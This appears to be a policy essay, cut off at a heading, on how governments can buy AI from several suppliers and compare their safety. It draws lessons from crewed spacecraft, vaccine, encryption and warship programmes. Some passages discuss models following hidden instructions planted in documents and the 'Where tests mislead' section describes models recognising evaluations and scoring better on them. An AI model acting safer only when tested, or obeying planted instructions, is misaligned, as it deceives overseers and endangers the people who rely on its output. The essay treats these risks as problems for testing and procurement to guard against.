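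Both companies missed that date by years. SpaceX first flew astronauts in May 2020, and NASA certified its Crew Dragon capsule later that year. By June 2026 Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. Propulsion faults reduced its manoeuvrability as it approached the station, although the crew docked safely. NASA sent the capsule back empty that September. The two astronauts, whose test flight was planned to last eight to 14 days, returned on a SpaceX flight in March 2025.

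If NASA had signed with Boeing alone, it would still have no American spacecraft certified to carry its crews. That was a realistic possibility in 2014, when Boeing got the larger contract. The inspector general later found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had already flown. Soyuz could hardly have filled the gap, because Russia was halving its flights. In 2019 the inspector general expected that a further delay would leave only one astronaut on the American side of the space station, with little time for research. NASA was then spending $3 billion to $4 billion a year on the station, more than the original price of the entire SpaceX contract.

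NASA could have bought the same 12 flights from SpaceX alone and saved most of what it paid Boeing. But in 2014 SpaceX had never flown a person, and NASA had good reason to doubt that either company would succeed on time.

The second supplier also cost more than the original contracts suggested. The inspector general estimated the average price of a seat at about $90 million on Starliner and $55 million on Dragon. In 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices for four missions in return for faster preparation, citing a possible 18-month gap in flights. Five days later, Boeing offered NASA up to five Soyuz seats covering the same period for another $373.5 million.

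Several officials told the auditors that keeping Boeing as a second provider was a significant consideration in paying the premium, and senior managers believed Boeing could not continue without higher prices. NASA did not ask SpaceX for an offer, though SpaceX needed only 24 months to prepare a mission and Boeing needed 32. The auditors judged $187 million of the premium unnecessary. NASA wanted two providers so much that Boeing could charge more despite being slower, even though having a second supplier is supposed to give the buyer more bargaining power.

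This commitment may also have made the 2024 flight more dangerous. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the aim of having two providers had been allowed to "influence engineering and operational decisions". The Space Review quotes him calling Starliner "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles". He also said witnesses had described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The inspector general found that NASA had not used its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it had not fully analysed the simulation failures. Dragon gave NASA a safer way to bring the crew home, but NASA's wish for an alternative to Dragon had probably made it too willing to fly them on Starliner.

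Boeing had not resolved Starliner's helium leaks and propulsion failures as of March 2026, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026). NASA (2026) announced in September that Starliner would fly cargo in December or January and astronauts by 2028, and would later move from the Atlas V rocket to the newer Vulcan. In November a Vulcan failed to reach orbit and lost 40 satellites, according to The Vanguard USA's *ULA Blames Low Booster Performance for Vulcan Failure* (2026). NASA plans to close the station in 2030, so Boeing would provide only about two years of regular service even if it kept to schedule. Dragon is the only American crew vehicle in operation, and SpaceX plans to phase it out, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026).

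NASA funded eight companies early in this programme, and only SpaceX has produced a certified crew vehicle. The programme looks less successful when all eight are counted than when SpaceX is considered alone, although the success rate is not one in eight, because some of the others worked only on components.

### Six vaccines on three technologies

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 with the goal of 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the two departments running it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress.

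The money went to six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. An mRNA vaccine gives the body genetic instructions for making the spike protein on the virus's surface. A live-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver instructions for the same protein. A protein vaccine contains the protein itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

The government had placed large orders for all six by the end of summer 2020, before any had finished its final trial. The amounts in the table are those the health department announced at the time, and some companies had already received development money.

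| Vaccine | Technology | Large order in 2020 | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95bn | Authorised December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.5bn | Authorised December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Live vector | $1.0bn | Authorised February 2021, restricted in 2022 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6bn | Authorised July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Live vector | $1.2bn | Never authorised |
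| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | About $2.0bn | Never authorised |

About half of these initial orders went to the three vaccines that played no part in the American vaccination campaign of 2021.

The mRNA vaccines came first partly because a company can design one from the virus's genetic sequence and make it without growing the protein in living cells. Each showed about 95% efficacy in its final trial. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed two months later. A contractor's plant in Baltimore that was making both this vaccine and AstraZeneca's contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's with material from the other. Regulators restricted use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2022 because of rare, dangerous blood clots.

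AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for about six weeks in the autumn of 2020 while regulators investigated a participant's illness, and by the time the results arrived, the United States had enough of other vaccines. Novavax had never brought a vaccine to market and struggled to manufacture one consistently at scale. Sanofi and GSK had to repeat a mid-stage trial because their early formulation contained too little protein to produce a good immune response in older adults.

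An official who picked one of the six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of an authorised vaccine in December 2020, an even chance by the end of February 2021, and a one-in-three chance of never getting one. A careful official might have done worse than by picking at random because, as with Boeing, experience was a poor guide to who would finish first. Sanofi and GSK were two of the world's largest vaccine makers, and their protein technology was already used in a licensed flu vaccine, whereas regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine.

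Funding vaccines that failed cost little compared with waiting longer for one that worked. The main relief law of March 2020 provided over $2 trillion in emergency assistance, according to GAO. If an earlier vaccine reduced the need for such spending by even 1%, it saved $20 billion, more than the programme had committed by the end of 2020. Nelson's case for developing several prototypes at once is strongest when a month of delay is very expensive, as it was in the pandemic.

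Operation Warp Speed deserves less credit for the first Covid-19 vaccine, Pfizer's, than for the others. Pfizer took no federal money to develop it, and the government's order depended on the vaccine succeeding. The vaccine would probably have arrived without the programme, though perhaps with fewer doses ready.

Much of the speed came from taking financial risks. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were running, even though the doses would be worthless if the candidate failed, and the government bore some of that risk. Companies also combined trial phases or ran them concurrently. But GAO found that every company still collected initial safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting large trials. The first authorisations were based on about two months of monitoring after the second dose.

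The six vaccines shared some risks even though they used three different technologies. GAO explains that all six trained the immune system on the spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if that had been the wrong target. They also competed for the same materials. One plant waited four to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week, and officials drew up a list of critical supplies that all six vaccines needed. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the two authorised suppliers were due to deliver by the end of March.

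American officials chose six of the more than 250 COVID-19 vaccines in development around the world, and four of the six eventually won authorisation. That result is some evidence of the officials' judgement but little evidence of how often vaccine projects succeed. The virus also turned out to be fairly easy to vaccinate against. Researchers have tried many approaches to an HIV vaccine over four decades without getting one licensed, and people don't cite that effort as a model of parallel funding.

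### An open competition to find safe encryption

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the encryption that now protects bank transfers and internet traffic. In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. This competition resembles a search for safe AI more closely than the spacecraft and vaccine programmes do, because NIST most wanted encryption that would withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail.

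NIST published the designs and invited anyone to attack them. It then removed candidates over several rounds.

| Date | What remained |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | 82 submissions |
| December 2017 | 69 accepted as complete |
| January 2019 | 26 |
| July 2020 | 15, of which seven were finalists |
| July 2022 | Four chosen as standards, four more kept for study |
| March 2025 | One of those four chosen as a backup |

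The competition set a precise standard for general-use encryption methods. An attacker who can get other encrypted messages decrypted at will must still learn nothing about the target message. Usually nobody can prove outright that a method meets this standard, so designers show that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem widely believed to be hard. Other cryptographers then look for a shortcut.

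Rainbow, a digital signature method first published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, published an attack that recovered a secret key for Rainbow's lowest security setting in about a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, was broken at the end of July, less than a month after NIST had kept it for further study. The idea behind it had been public since 2011. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves, mathematical objects that cryptographers have used for decades. The method also required each user to publish where the map sent certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, used a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the whole map from those points. Their program broke the smallest version of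 SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

SIKE's designers accepted the result and advised against using SIKE (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*).

A government that had commissioned one method in 2017 could easily have chosen badly. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who entered the competition and has often criticised NIST's handling of it, reported in 2023 that nearly half of the 69 first-round candidates were weaker than their designers had claimed. An informed buyer would have avoided many of those, but might still have chosen SIKE for its unusually small keys. If agencies had installed SIKE alone, anyone who had recorded their traffic could have started reading it in August 2022.

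ML-KEM, the main method NIST chose for agreeing on keys, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the three signature methods NIST chose in 2022 also rely on lattices, so a single mathematical discovery could damage several standards at once. For the fourth round, NIST kept only candidates based on different mathematics, and in March 2025 it selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. CyberInsider's *NIST selects HQC as a backup post quantum encryption algorithm* quotes Dustin Moody, who leads the project, as wanting "a backup standard that is based on a different math approach".

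NIST chose HQC over BIKE, a rival that also relies on codes, because it had more confidence in HQC's security and ranked security above performance in its criteria. It accepted some loss of efficiency as a result. Alagic and colleagues report that HQC's public keys are 41% to 47% larger than BIKE's and its encrypted messages about three times as large, though HQC is faster at most operations. Another candidate, Classic McEliece, needs public keys more than 100 times the size of HQC's at the lowest security level.

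NIST published the competition's first three standards in August 2024, almost eight years after its call for proposals, and SecurityWeek reports that the final version of HQC is expected in 2027. NIST did not pay the entrants. Universities, companies and research grants funded the designs and attacks, and the prize was a place in a worldwide standard.

Selection bias is harder to detect here than in the other two programmes. Trials showed whether a vaccine protected people, but the surviving encryption methods are only the ones that nobody has publicly broken. Rainbow appeared secure for almost 17 years before it was broken. A candidate may have a good record only because few people have tried to break it.

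### Two warships and no choice between them

In 2004 the US Navy hired two teams to design the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast vessel for coastal waters. Lockheed Martin's team proposed a steel ship with a single hull, while General Dynamics and the shipbuilder Austal proposed an aluminium ship with three hulls. The Navy announced in 2009 that it would choose one of the designs. But at the end of 2010, with one ship of each design in service, it got permission from Congress to order ten more of each.

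Competition brought prices below those of the first ships, but they stayed well above the Navy's original target of $220 million. The Navy also had to maintain separate spare parts, training and repair arrangements for each design, and both designs had faults. The gear that joins the engines failed on several of the Lockheed ships, and hulls of the other design cracked. In 2023 the Navy retired USS Sioux City less than five years after commissioning her, although it had designed the class to serve for about 25 years.

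Buying two ship designs also did nothing to protect the Navy from problems with the equipment they shared. Both were supposed to carry the same set of interchangeable modules for hunting mines or submarines. The modules arrived years late, and the Navy eventually cancelled the one for hunting submarines. An agency that buys several AI models but runs them all on one cloud could make a similar mistake.

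### Which conditions hold for purchases of AI

NIST and Warp Speed had tests that a supplier could not pass by persuasion, and applied them before most people depended on the product. NASA did this less well with Starliner, and the Navy ordered 20 more ships before it knew how well either design worked. An agency can build a decent test of AI for ordinary office tasks, for example by having each model summarise the same maintenance records and asking experienced mechanics to mark the errors. Nothing available for testing AI safety matches a vaccine trial or a formal definition of secure encryption. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas a vaccine stays the same after its trial, so a competition as slow as NIST's would spend most of its time on models that nobody uses any more.

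The encryption competition's practice of letting outsiders attack the candidates is easier to copy. Outsiders could study every detail of SIKE, and they can at least run and modify an open-weight model. With a proprietary model, they usually have to use the developer's service and follow its rules. A government could make access for independent attackers a condition of sale, but on classified networks those attackers would need security clearances. Far fewer people would qualify than the number of cryptographers who had a chance to break SIKE.

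The leading AI developers use similar data and methods, so buying from several of them mostly doesn't provide different technical approaches. Buying ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok is probably more like backing three mRNA vaccines than backing one vaccine of each type. It protects against one company's mistakes or a dispute with that company, but less well against a weakness in the shared approach. A closer equivalent to HQC would be a system that does the same job in a different way, perhaps with lower performance, such as conventional software whose rules an engineer can inspect.

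Someone also has to pay for the unsuccessful attempts. Warp Speed paid for them through large orders, NASA paid part of the cost, and NIST left entrants to pay their own. Investors and commercial customers already pay for general-purpose AI models, but they don't pay to get a model onto a classified network, and a company may never recover that cost if no orders follow. A buyer that wants smaller developers to compete on classified networks would probably have to pay part of the cost, including for developers it later turns down.

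The buyer must then be willing to drop a supplier. NIST eliminated most of its candidates. NASA cut Sierra Nevada in 2014 but later found it very hard to drop Boeing, and the Navy never chose. The Pentagon announced no date for choosing among the four developers it hired in July 2025. This is the easiest condition for a government to meet, because it requires no new science. An agency can specify in each agreement when it will compare the systems, which tasks it will use, and how poor a result would end the orders. This is much harder to do after officials have promised, as NASA's did, that there will always be two suppliers.

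## How a buyer can tell which system is safer

For safety to affect which system an agency buys, the agency must state what the system will do and what could go wrong, run the same tests on every candidate, check the developers' claims, and rank the candidates by a rule it set beforehand. It must then act on the ranking, and test again whenever a developer changes its model. Governments already do several of these things, but seldom all of them for one purchase.

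### From a use to a test

The harms a buyer should measure depend on the job. For the air force office that wants summaries of maintenance records, the worst error is leaving out a cracked part, because the aircraft may then fly with it. Inventing a crack mostly wastes a mechanic's time. Someone could also hide an instruction in a supplier's document, and a model that followed it might send records to the wrong place. A model that rarely invents things may still follow hidden instructions, so the office needs a separate measure for each harm. It also has to test every system with the same documents, software and permissions, because a system that can't send email, for example, may look safer for that reason alone.

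Agencies find it difficult to tell which AI system is safer. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examines 13 purchases of AI, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments and the GSA. Officials at all four, and at the Commerce Department, said they had trouble choosing methods for testing AI before and after an award. NIST staff told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Officials who wanted AI to help assess veterans' benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they had too few technical experts. The auditors did not pick the 13 purchases at random, so these accounts do not show how common the problems are.

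The White House budget office said in April 2025 that agencies should test AI before buying it and throughout its use. It also said that independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the real work as closely as possible. A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model to answer them.

Two of the purchases that GAO reviewed show how considering several vendors can help an agency test AI systems. Officials running Maven awarded small contracts to several AI companies and tried their products before committing to larger orders. GSA is running reliability tests on the leading models on its USAi portal before it awards multiyear contracts. It also repeats its performance tests over time, partly to judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher.

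### The British competition for planning software

A British competition in January 2026 came closer to a full common test. The government wanted software to help local planning officers assess householder applications for work such as loft conversions and extensions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the purchase for the housing ministry and required five bidders each to build a working prototype in two weeks, without pay.

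The invitation to tender, *Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) Solution Procurement* (Hall, 2025), set out the test. DSIT gave every bidder the same 60 past cases with verified outcomes. Bidders had to report how many cases their system failed to finish, how many it decided correctly, how many of those it decided for the right reasons, and how many false positives it produced. They also had to show which policies the system had relied on and where it was uncertain. At the end of each demonstration, officials gave the bidder three new cases to run live. Councils had already decided these cases but not yet made them public. Officials planned to mark the demonstration immediately and seal the marks until they had evaluated the written bids, so that a well-written proposal could not raise a weak prototype's mark.

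This was much better than judging proposals alone, but it had two weaknesses as a test of safety. Bidders had the answers to the 60 cases and reported their own results, so a good score may partly have reflected tuning to those cases. Only three cases were unseen. A system that gets one case in ten wrong will get all three right 73% of the time, and one that gets a third of its cases wrong will do so 30% of the time.

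Sixty unseen cases would have been more informative, though a system that got all of them right could still have a true error rate of nearly 5%. A buyer needs roughly 1,100 cases per system to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence. There are enough past planning decisions for a test of that size, but often too few examples of rarer and more serious failures.

Google won, partnering with its subsidiary DeepMind and with Faculty, a British AI company. The award notice, DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), gives the value as £6.9 million before tax and lists the losing bidders as AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting. Officials had encouraged frontier developers to bid with smaller British firms, according to the trade association techUK (2025), but the notice records no bids from small or medium-sized companies. Two weeks of unpaid work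 may have put some of them off.

DSIT made the later stages of the contract, including the national roll-out, optional. The tool, now called PlanAssist, went first to Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils. At the end of October 2026 the housing ministry announced that it would extend trials on real applications to 15 councils, as OKDIARIO reported in *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*. But only one supplier is under contract, so the ministry has no rival prototype to run on the same applications and can compare PlanAssist only with planning officers working unaided.

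### What developers say about their own systems

*Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a post by Larter and Thacker (2026) on Google DeepMind's website, reports that PlanAssist reduces the time officers spend assessing a householder application by up to 58% and that officers approved more than 70% of its reports without changes. Neither figure measures how often the reports are wrong. An officer may leave a report unchanged because it is right or because he did not look closely. Careless review would matter because the safeguard, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*, is that a qualified officer reviews and approves every assessment.

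Vendors often answer questions about performance with figures like these. The best evidence comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies, mostly state and local. It asks AI vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions about how their system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored each FactSheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then resolved their disagreements.

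Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor said only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Just over half got the lowest score on evaluation (the paper gives both 21 and 22). Of the 21 that reported no performance results, 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer comparing two FactSheets could not tell which product was more accurate.

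The Coalition publishes many of the answers vendors give on its FactSheet form in a searchable registry. Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a chance to attract customers, but vendors also worried that competitors would get technical details through public-records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and could not answer questions about its training. Buyers did not always press them, and one city finance specialist wanted to know only whether the product solved the problem. The researchers advise the Coalition not to certify quality based on FactSheets alone, and suggest using them to start conversations that lead to trials or independent audits.

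The vendors in the sample chose to deal with the Coalition, and many are small, so frontier developers selling to the Pentagon may disclose more, especially in confidence. But a buyer also needs staff who can judge the answers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, interviewed 18 employees of seven American cities. Staff in cities that had not adapted their purchasing to AI felt unprepared to interpret vendors' performance figures. Some vendors cited trade secrecy to avoid basic questions. Many AI tools also cost too little to require a competition, so nobody compared them with alternatives.

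A buyer considering several systems can at least insist that each developer report the same safety measure on the same test cases, so that the results are comparable. It can agree to keep the results confidential and rerun a sample of the tests itself. The buyer can more easily turn down a developer that refuses if others have agreed.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is the published formula by which a buyer turns price, performance and safety into a ranking of bids. Suppose three vendors charge the same price and the buyer has scored each system out of 100 for capability and for safety. With w as the weight on safety, the total is:

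total = (1 − w) × capability + w × safety

| Vendor | Capability | Safety | w = 0.2 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | **84.0** | 82.5 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| B | 86 | 75 | 83.8 | **83.25** | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 82.0 | 82.5 | **83.0** | **85.0** |

Vendor A wins at a weight of 0.2 on safety, B at 0.25 and C at 0.3, so three reasonable officials could each choose a different vendor from the same test results. At 0.2, a vendor can make up for losing four points of safety by gaining one point of capability. Officials will probably find it easier to judge that trade than to choose a weight in the abstract. They should decide before they see the bids, or they may be tempted to pick the weight that favours the vendor they already like.

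A safety floor of 70 excludes A however much weight safety is given. Floors suit harms that no amount of capability can make up for, such as leaking classified records. They are also harder to weaken quietly than weights, since a low weight can make a safety test almost irrelevant without anyone saying so. But a floor depends on a test that is accurate near the pass mark. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of ten points, B will fail about three times in ten despite a true score of 75, and A will pass about one time in six. An average score can also hide a failure on one harm. B's 75 might combine 95 for protecting personal data with 55 for resisting hidden instructions, which is a reason to set a floor for each serious harm.

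The effect of a weight also depends on how the buyer converts results into points. Suppose the buyer rescales each column so that the best vendor gets 100 and the worst gets zero. B then has 60 for capability and 50 for safety. At a weight of 0.5, B wins with 55 points to 50 for each of the others, although C wins clearly on the original scores. Bidders therefore learn little from a published weight unless the buyer also publishes the conversion.

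The economist Yeon-Koo Che worked out the standard theory in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). In his model, each firm offers a price and a quality, the buyer's formula combines them into a score, and the highest score wins. The buyer does not know the firms' costs. Che found that a buyer who can commit to a formula should give quality less weight in it than the buyer's true preferences would. The most efficient firm's cost advantage grows with the quality the buyer demands, and the firm keeps part of that advantage as profit. By asking for somewhat less quality, the buyer loses a little value but pays less. If officials could reconsider after seeing the offers, the buyer cannot commit, and the formula has to match what the buyer really wants.

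This is a poor argument for giving safety a low weight, because Che's buyer bears all the consequences of low quality and can verify the quality it receives. When a government's AI system fails, much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the purchase, and nobody can fully verify safety in advance. Che's model is more useful for showing that the formula affects what firms offer as well as which one wins.

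In the British planning competition, the demonstration counted for 40% of the total score, price for 20%, and "social value", such as apprenticeships and support for small businesses, for 10%. Seven other parts of the written bid shared the remaining 30%. There was no separate safety score, but accuracy and critical errors counted within the demonstration. Hall also describes pass-or-fail requirements on where the supplier keeps data, cyber security and data protection. Bidders could pass these by committing to meet them, which was not true of the floor of 70 in the example.

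### Who tests models for governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which also ran the encryption competition. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its first agreements with developers, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements are voluntary, so they do not give the government a right to test whatever it might buy. CAISI concentrates on threats to national security, such as models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

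In September 2025 CAISI published the kind of comparison buyers need, testing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, alongside American ones. It found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those using the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. But this did not help the Pentagon choose a supplier, because Congress soon banned DeepSeek's products from defence contracts, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *AI Supply Chain and Security*. An official choosing between ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok needs the same comparison for those three. CAISI may be reluctant to publish one, since it relies on the developers' consent for early access.

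Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work inside DSIT. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before release by agreement with developers, and in late 2024 it published joint reports with its American counterpart on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. It also offers Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, which any department could use to run the same test on several vendors' systems.

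Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which Congress passed in December 2025, orders a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses and guidelines for evaluating those it may buy. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built the model, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The level of assessment is to depend on how risky the use is.

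The timetable is slow for a fast-moving market. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year and is not used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A model that helps 40 analysts choose targets could go without the assessment required for a widely used chatbot that drafts emails. Congress also set no minimum performance standards, which keeps soon-outdated numbers out of the law but leaves the department free to set low standards.

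### Which results reach purchasing officers

A purchasing officer can read whatever the two institutes publish, but those reports mostly concern extreme misuse and contain little about tasks like summarising maintenance records. The institutes share unpublished results with the developer and some officials, but the officer has no general right to see them. GAO describes no purchase in which officials used CAISI's results to choose a supplier. This is only weak evidence that officials don't use them that way, because agencies had signed all 44 contracts and agreements by February 2025, when CAISI was about a year old.

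Buyers get test results most reliably when they do the testing themselves. The British officials who marked the prototypes also helped decide the award, and the GSA tests the models it is considering for its own portal. But agencies rarely pass on what they learn to one another. Officials at all of the agencies told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The emergency management agency found that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing types of home. Its staff told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. The veterans' department dropped a system for detecting suicide risk in survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. It also recorded no lessons, although it was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

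GAO recommended that all four agencies require their staff to collect such lessons and share them through a GSA database, and the agencies agreed. For example, if one hospital shared its record of the errors four models made, the next hospital would save much of the cost of testing them.

### Testing again after each update

A test result applies only to the version the buyer tested. The developer may later change the model, the filters around it or its standing instructions, and an integrator may connect it to new software. Any of these changes can make a system less safe without making it look different to users. An agency with four vendors that each make four significant changes a year needs 16 rounds of testing a year, compared with four for a single vendor. It can limit this work by running a short set of automated tests after every change and saving the full set for major releases.

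The contract has to let the buyer test new versions. It should require notice of changes, give the buyer time to test the new version while the old one keeps running, and let the buyer stop orders if the new version falls below a minimum standard. The GSA's clause of September 2026 covers notice. Agencies that buy through an existing contract may not be able to add the other terms. Emergency management officials who bought a planning tool this way to save time told GAO that they could not make the vendor test it after the award.

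### Where tests mislead

Some safety tests mainly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' general capability with their scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On a number of popular safety benchmarks, the more capable models did better. A buyer who used one of these to score safety would in effect be counting capability twice. Even a safety weight of 0.5 would then do little for a vendor like C, whose system is less capable but more careful. The buyer can check for this by seeing whether the safety test ever ranks the candidates differently from the capability test.

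A harder problem is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports how well models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The study shows that models can often recognise a test, but it does not show that they change their behaviour as a result. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

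In the scoring example, suppose vendor A's system recognises the test and scores 80 for safety, though it would score 60 in ordinary use. It clears the floor of 70. At a safety weight of 0.2 it wins easily with 88 points, and at 0.5 it ties with C on 85. As with other testing errors, the risk grows with the number of vendors.

Test cases drawn from an agency's own files are harder for a system to recognise than a published benchmark, and the agency can mix them into ordinary work after it awards the contracts. Staff can also check a random sample of each vendor's real outputs and compare the error rates with those from the original test. A system that does much worse in use than in the test should lose orders even if it had the highest test score.

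## When competition for contracts raises or lowers safety effort

The scoring example ranked three finished systems, but developers who know the scoring rule in advance can change what they build. People disagree about whether competition then makes developers more careful or less. Some expect them to compete on safety whenever the buyer pays for it, as they do on accuracy or speed. Others expect each developer to spend less time and money on whatever the buyer doesn't measure, and to cut back further as the competition gets closer. Both can be right about the same contract, because a buyer usually measures some kinds of safety and misses others.

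### Cutting what the contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is better known for its warnings, but it also offers the optimists some support. It asks when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a company. The article points out that if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among competing suppliers, a supplier that lowers quality gets a lower price and so has exactly the right incentives.

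Their main model describes a government that is stuck with one contractor. The contractor can work on reducing costs, which also harms quality, or on improving quality. The contract describes the service too loosely to forbid the cost cuts. Let c(e) be the saving from cost-cutting effort e, and b(e) the harm to quality. Further effort is worthwhile until c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, when the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover its own cost and the harm it does. But the contractor goes too far, continuing until c′(e) = 1, because it keeps the saving and leaves the harm to the government. It also does too little to improve quality, because it must bargain with the government over payment for improvements and gets only half the benefit.

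For example, the developer that summarises the air force's maintenance records might switch to a smaller, cheaper model that meets every term of the contract but misses more cracked parts. If the switch costs $1 million, saves the developer $3 million and does $2.5 million of harm, the developer gains $2 million, but the developer and the government together lose $500,000. In Hart and colleagues' model, government employees cut costs too little and have even weaker reasons to improve quality, so a contractor is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower than theirs.

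Having several vendors solves part of this problem. In the model, the government can see that quality has fallen but cannot prove it to a court. The air force doesn't need proof to give its next order to another developer, but this works only if switching is easy and the mechanics notice the missed cracks.

### Neglecting what nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers the harder case, in which the buyer cannot see one kind of quality. One of its examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and therefore spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Another is a builder who divides effort between finishing on time and attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential and the builder can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

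When the buyer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, they find that the best reward for the measured task is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much the cost of extra effort on one task rises as the supplier does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the supplier does more of it. If work on one task takes engineers away from the other, C₁₂ is positive, and the buyer should pay less for measured results than they are worth to it. If progress on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the buyer should pay more than they are worth to it.

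Suppose a developer has $10 million for safety work on a government system. It can split the money between making the system resist hidden instructions and keeping it reliable after months on an isolated network. The buyer tests only the first. The level of each quality equals the square root of the millions of dollars spent on it, so returns diminish. The developer cares equally about both because they affect its reputation, and the contract adds a reward for the tested one.

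| Contract's reward, relative to the developer's own concern | Spent on tested quality | Spent on untested quality | Tested quality | Untested quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | $5m | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Equal | $8m | $2m | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Double | $9m | $1m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Doubling the reward improves the test results the buyer sees by a third but lowers total safety by about a tenth. Close competition probably acts like a larger reward, because a slightly better score is then more likely to decide who wins the contract.

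But competition may also increase the budget. If the hope of winning leads the developer to spend $12.5 million, still with nine-tenths on the tested quality, total safety returns to 4.47, and any further spending raises it. The optimists can therefore be right even when the test is incomplete, provided competition brings in enough new money. The two kinds of work may also overlap. A tool that shows engineers why a model followed a hidden instruction might help them find faults nobody tested for, so rewarding the tested quality would improve untested qualities too. I expect some overlap, but a developer can also train a model narrowly to pass one test, which helps with nothing else.

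Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the others to someone else. A government could let developers compete for orders on tested performance and pay a separate team a flat fee to look for the faults that tests miss.

### Why more teams can mean less caution

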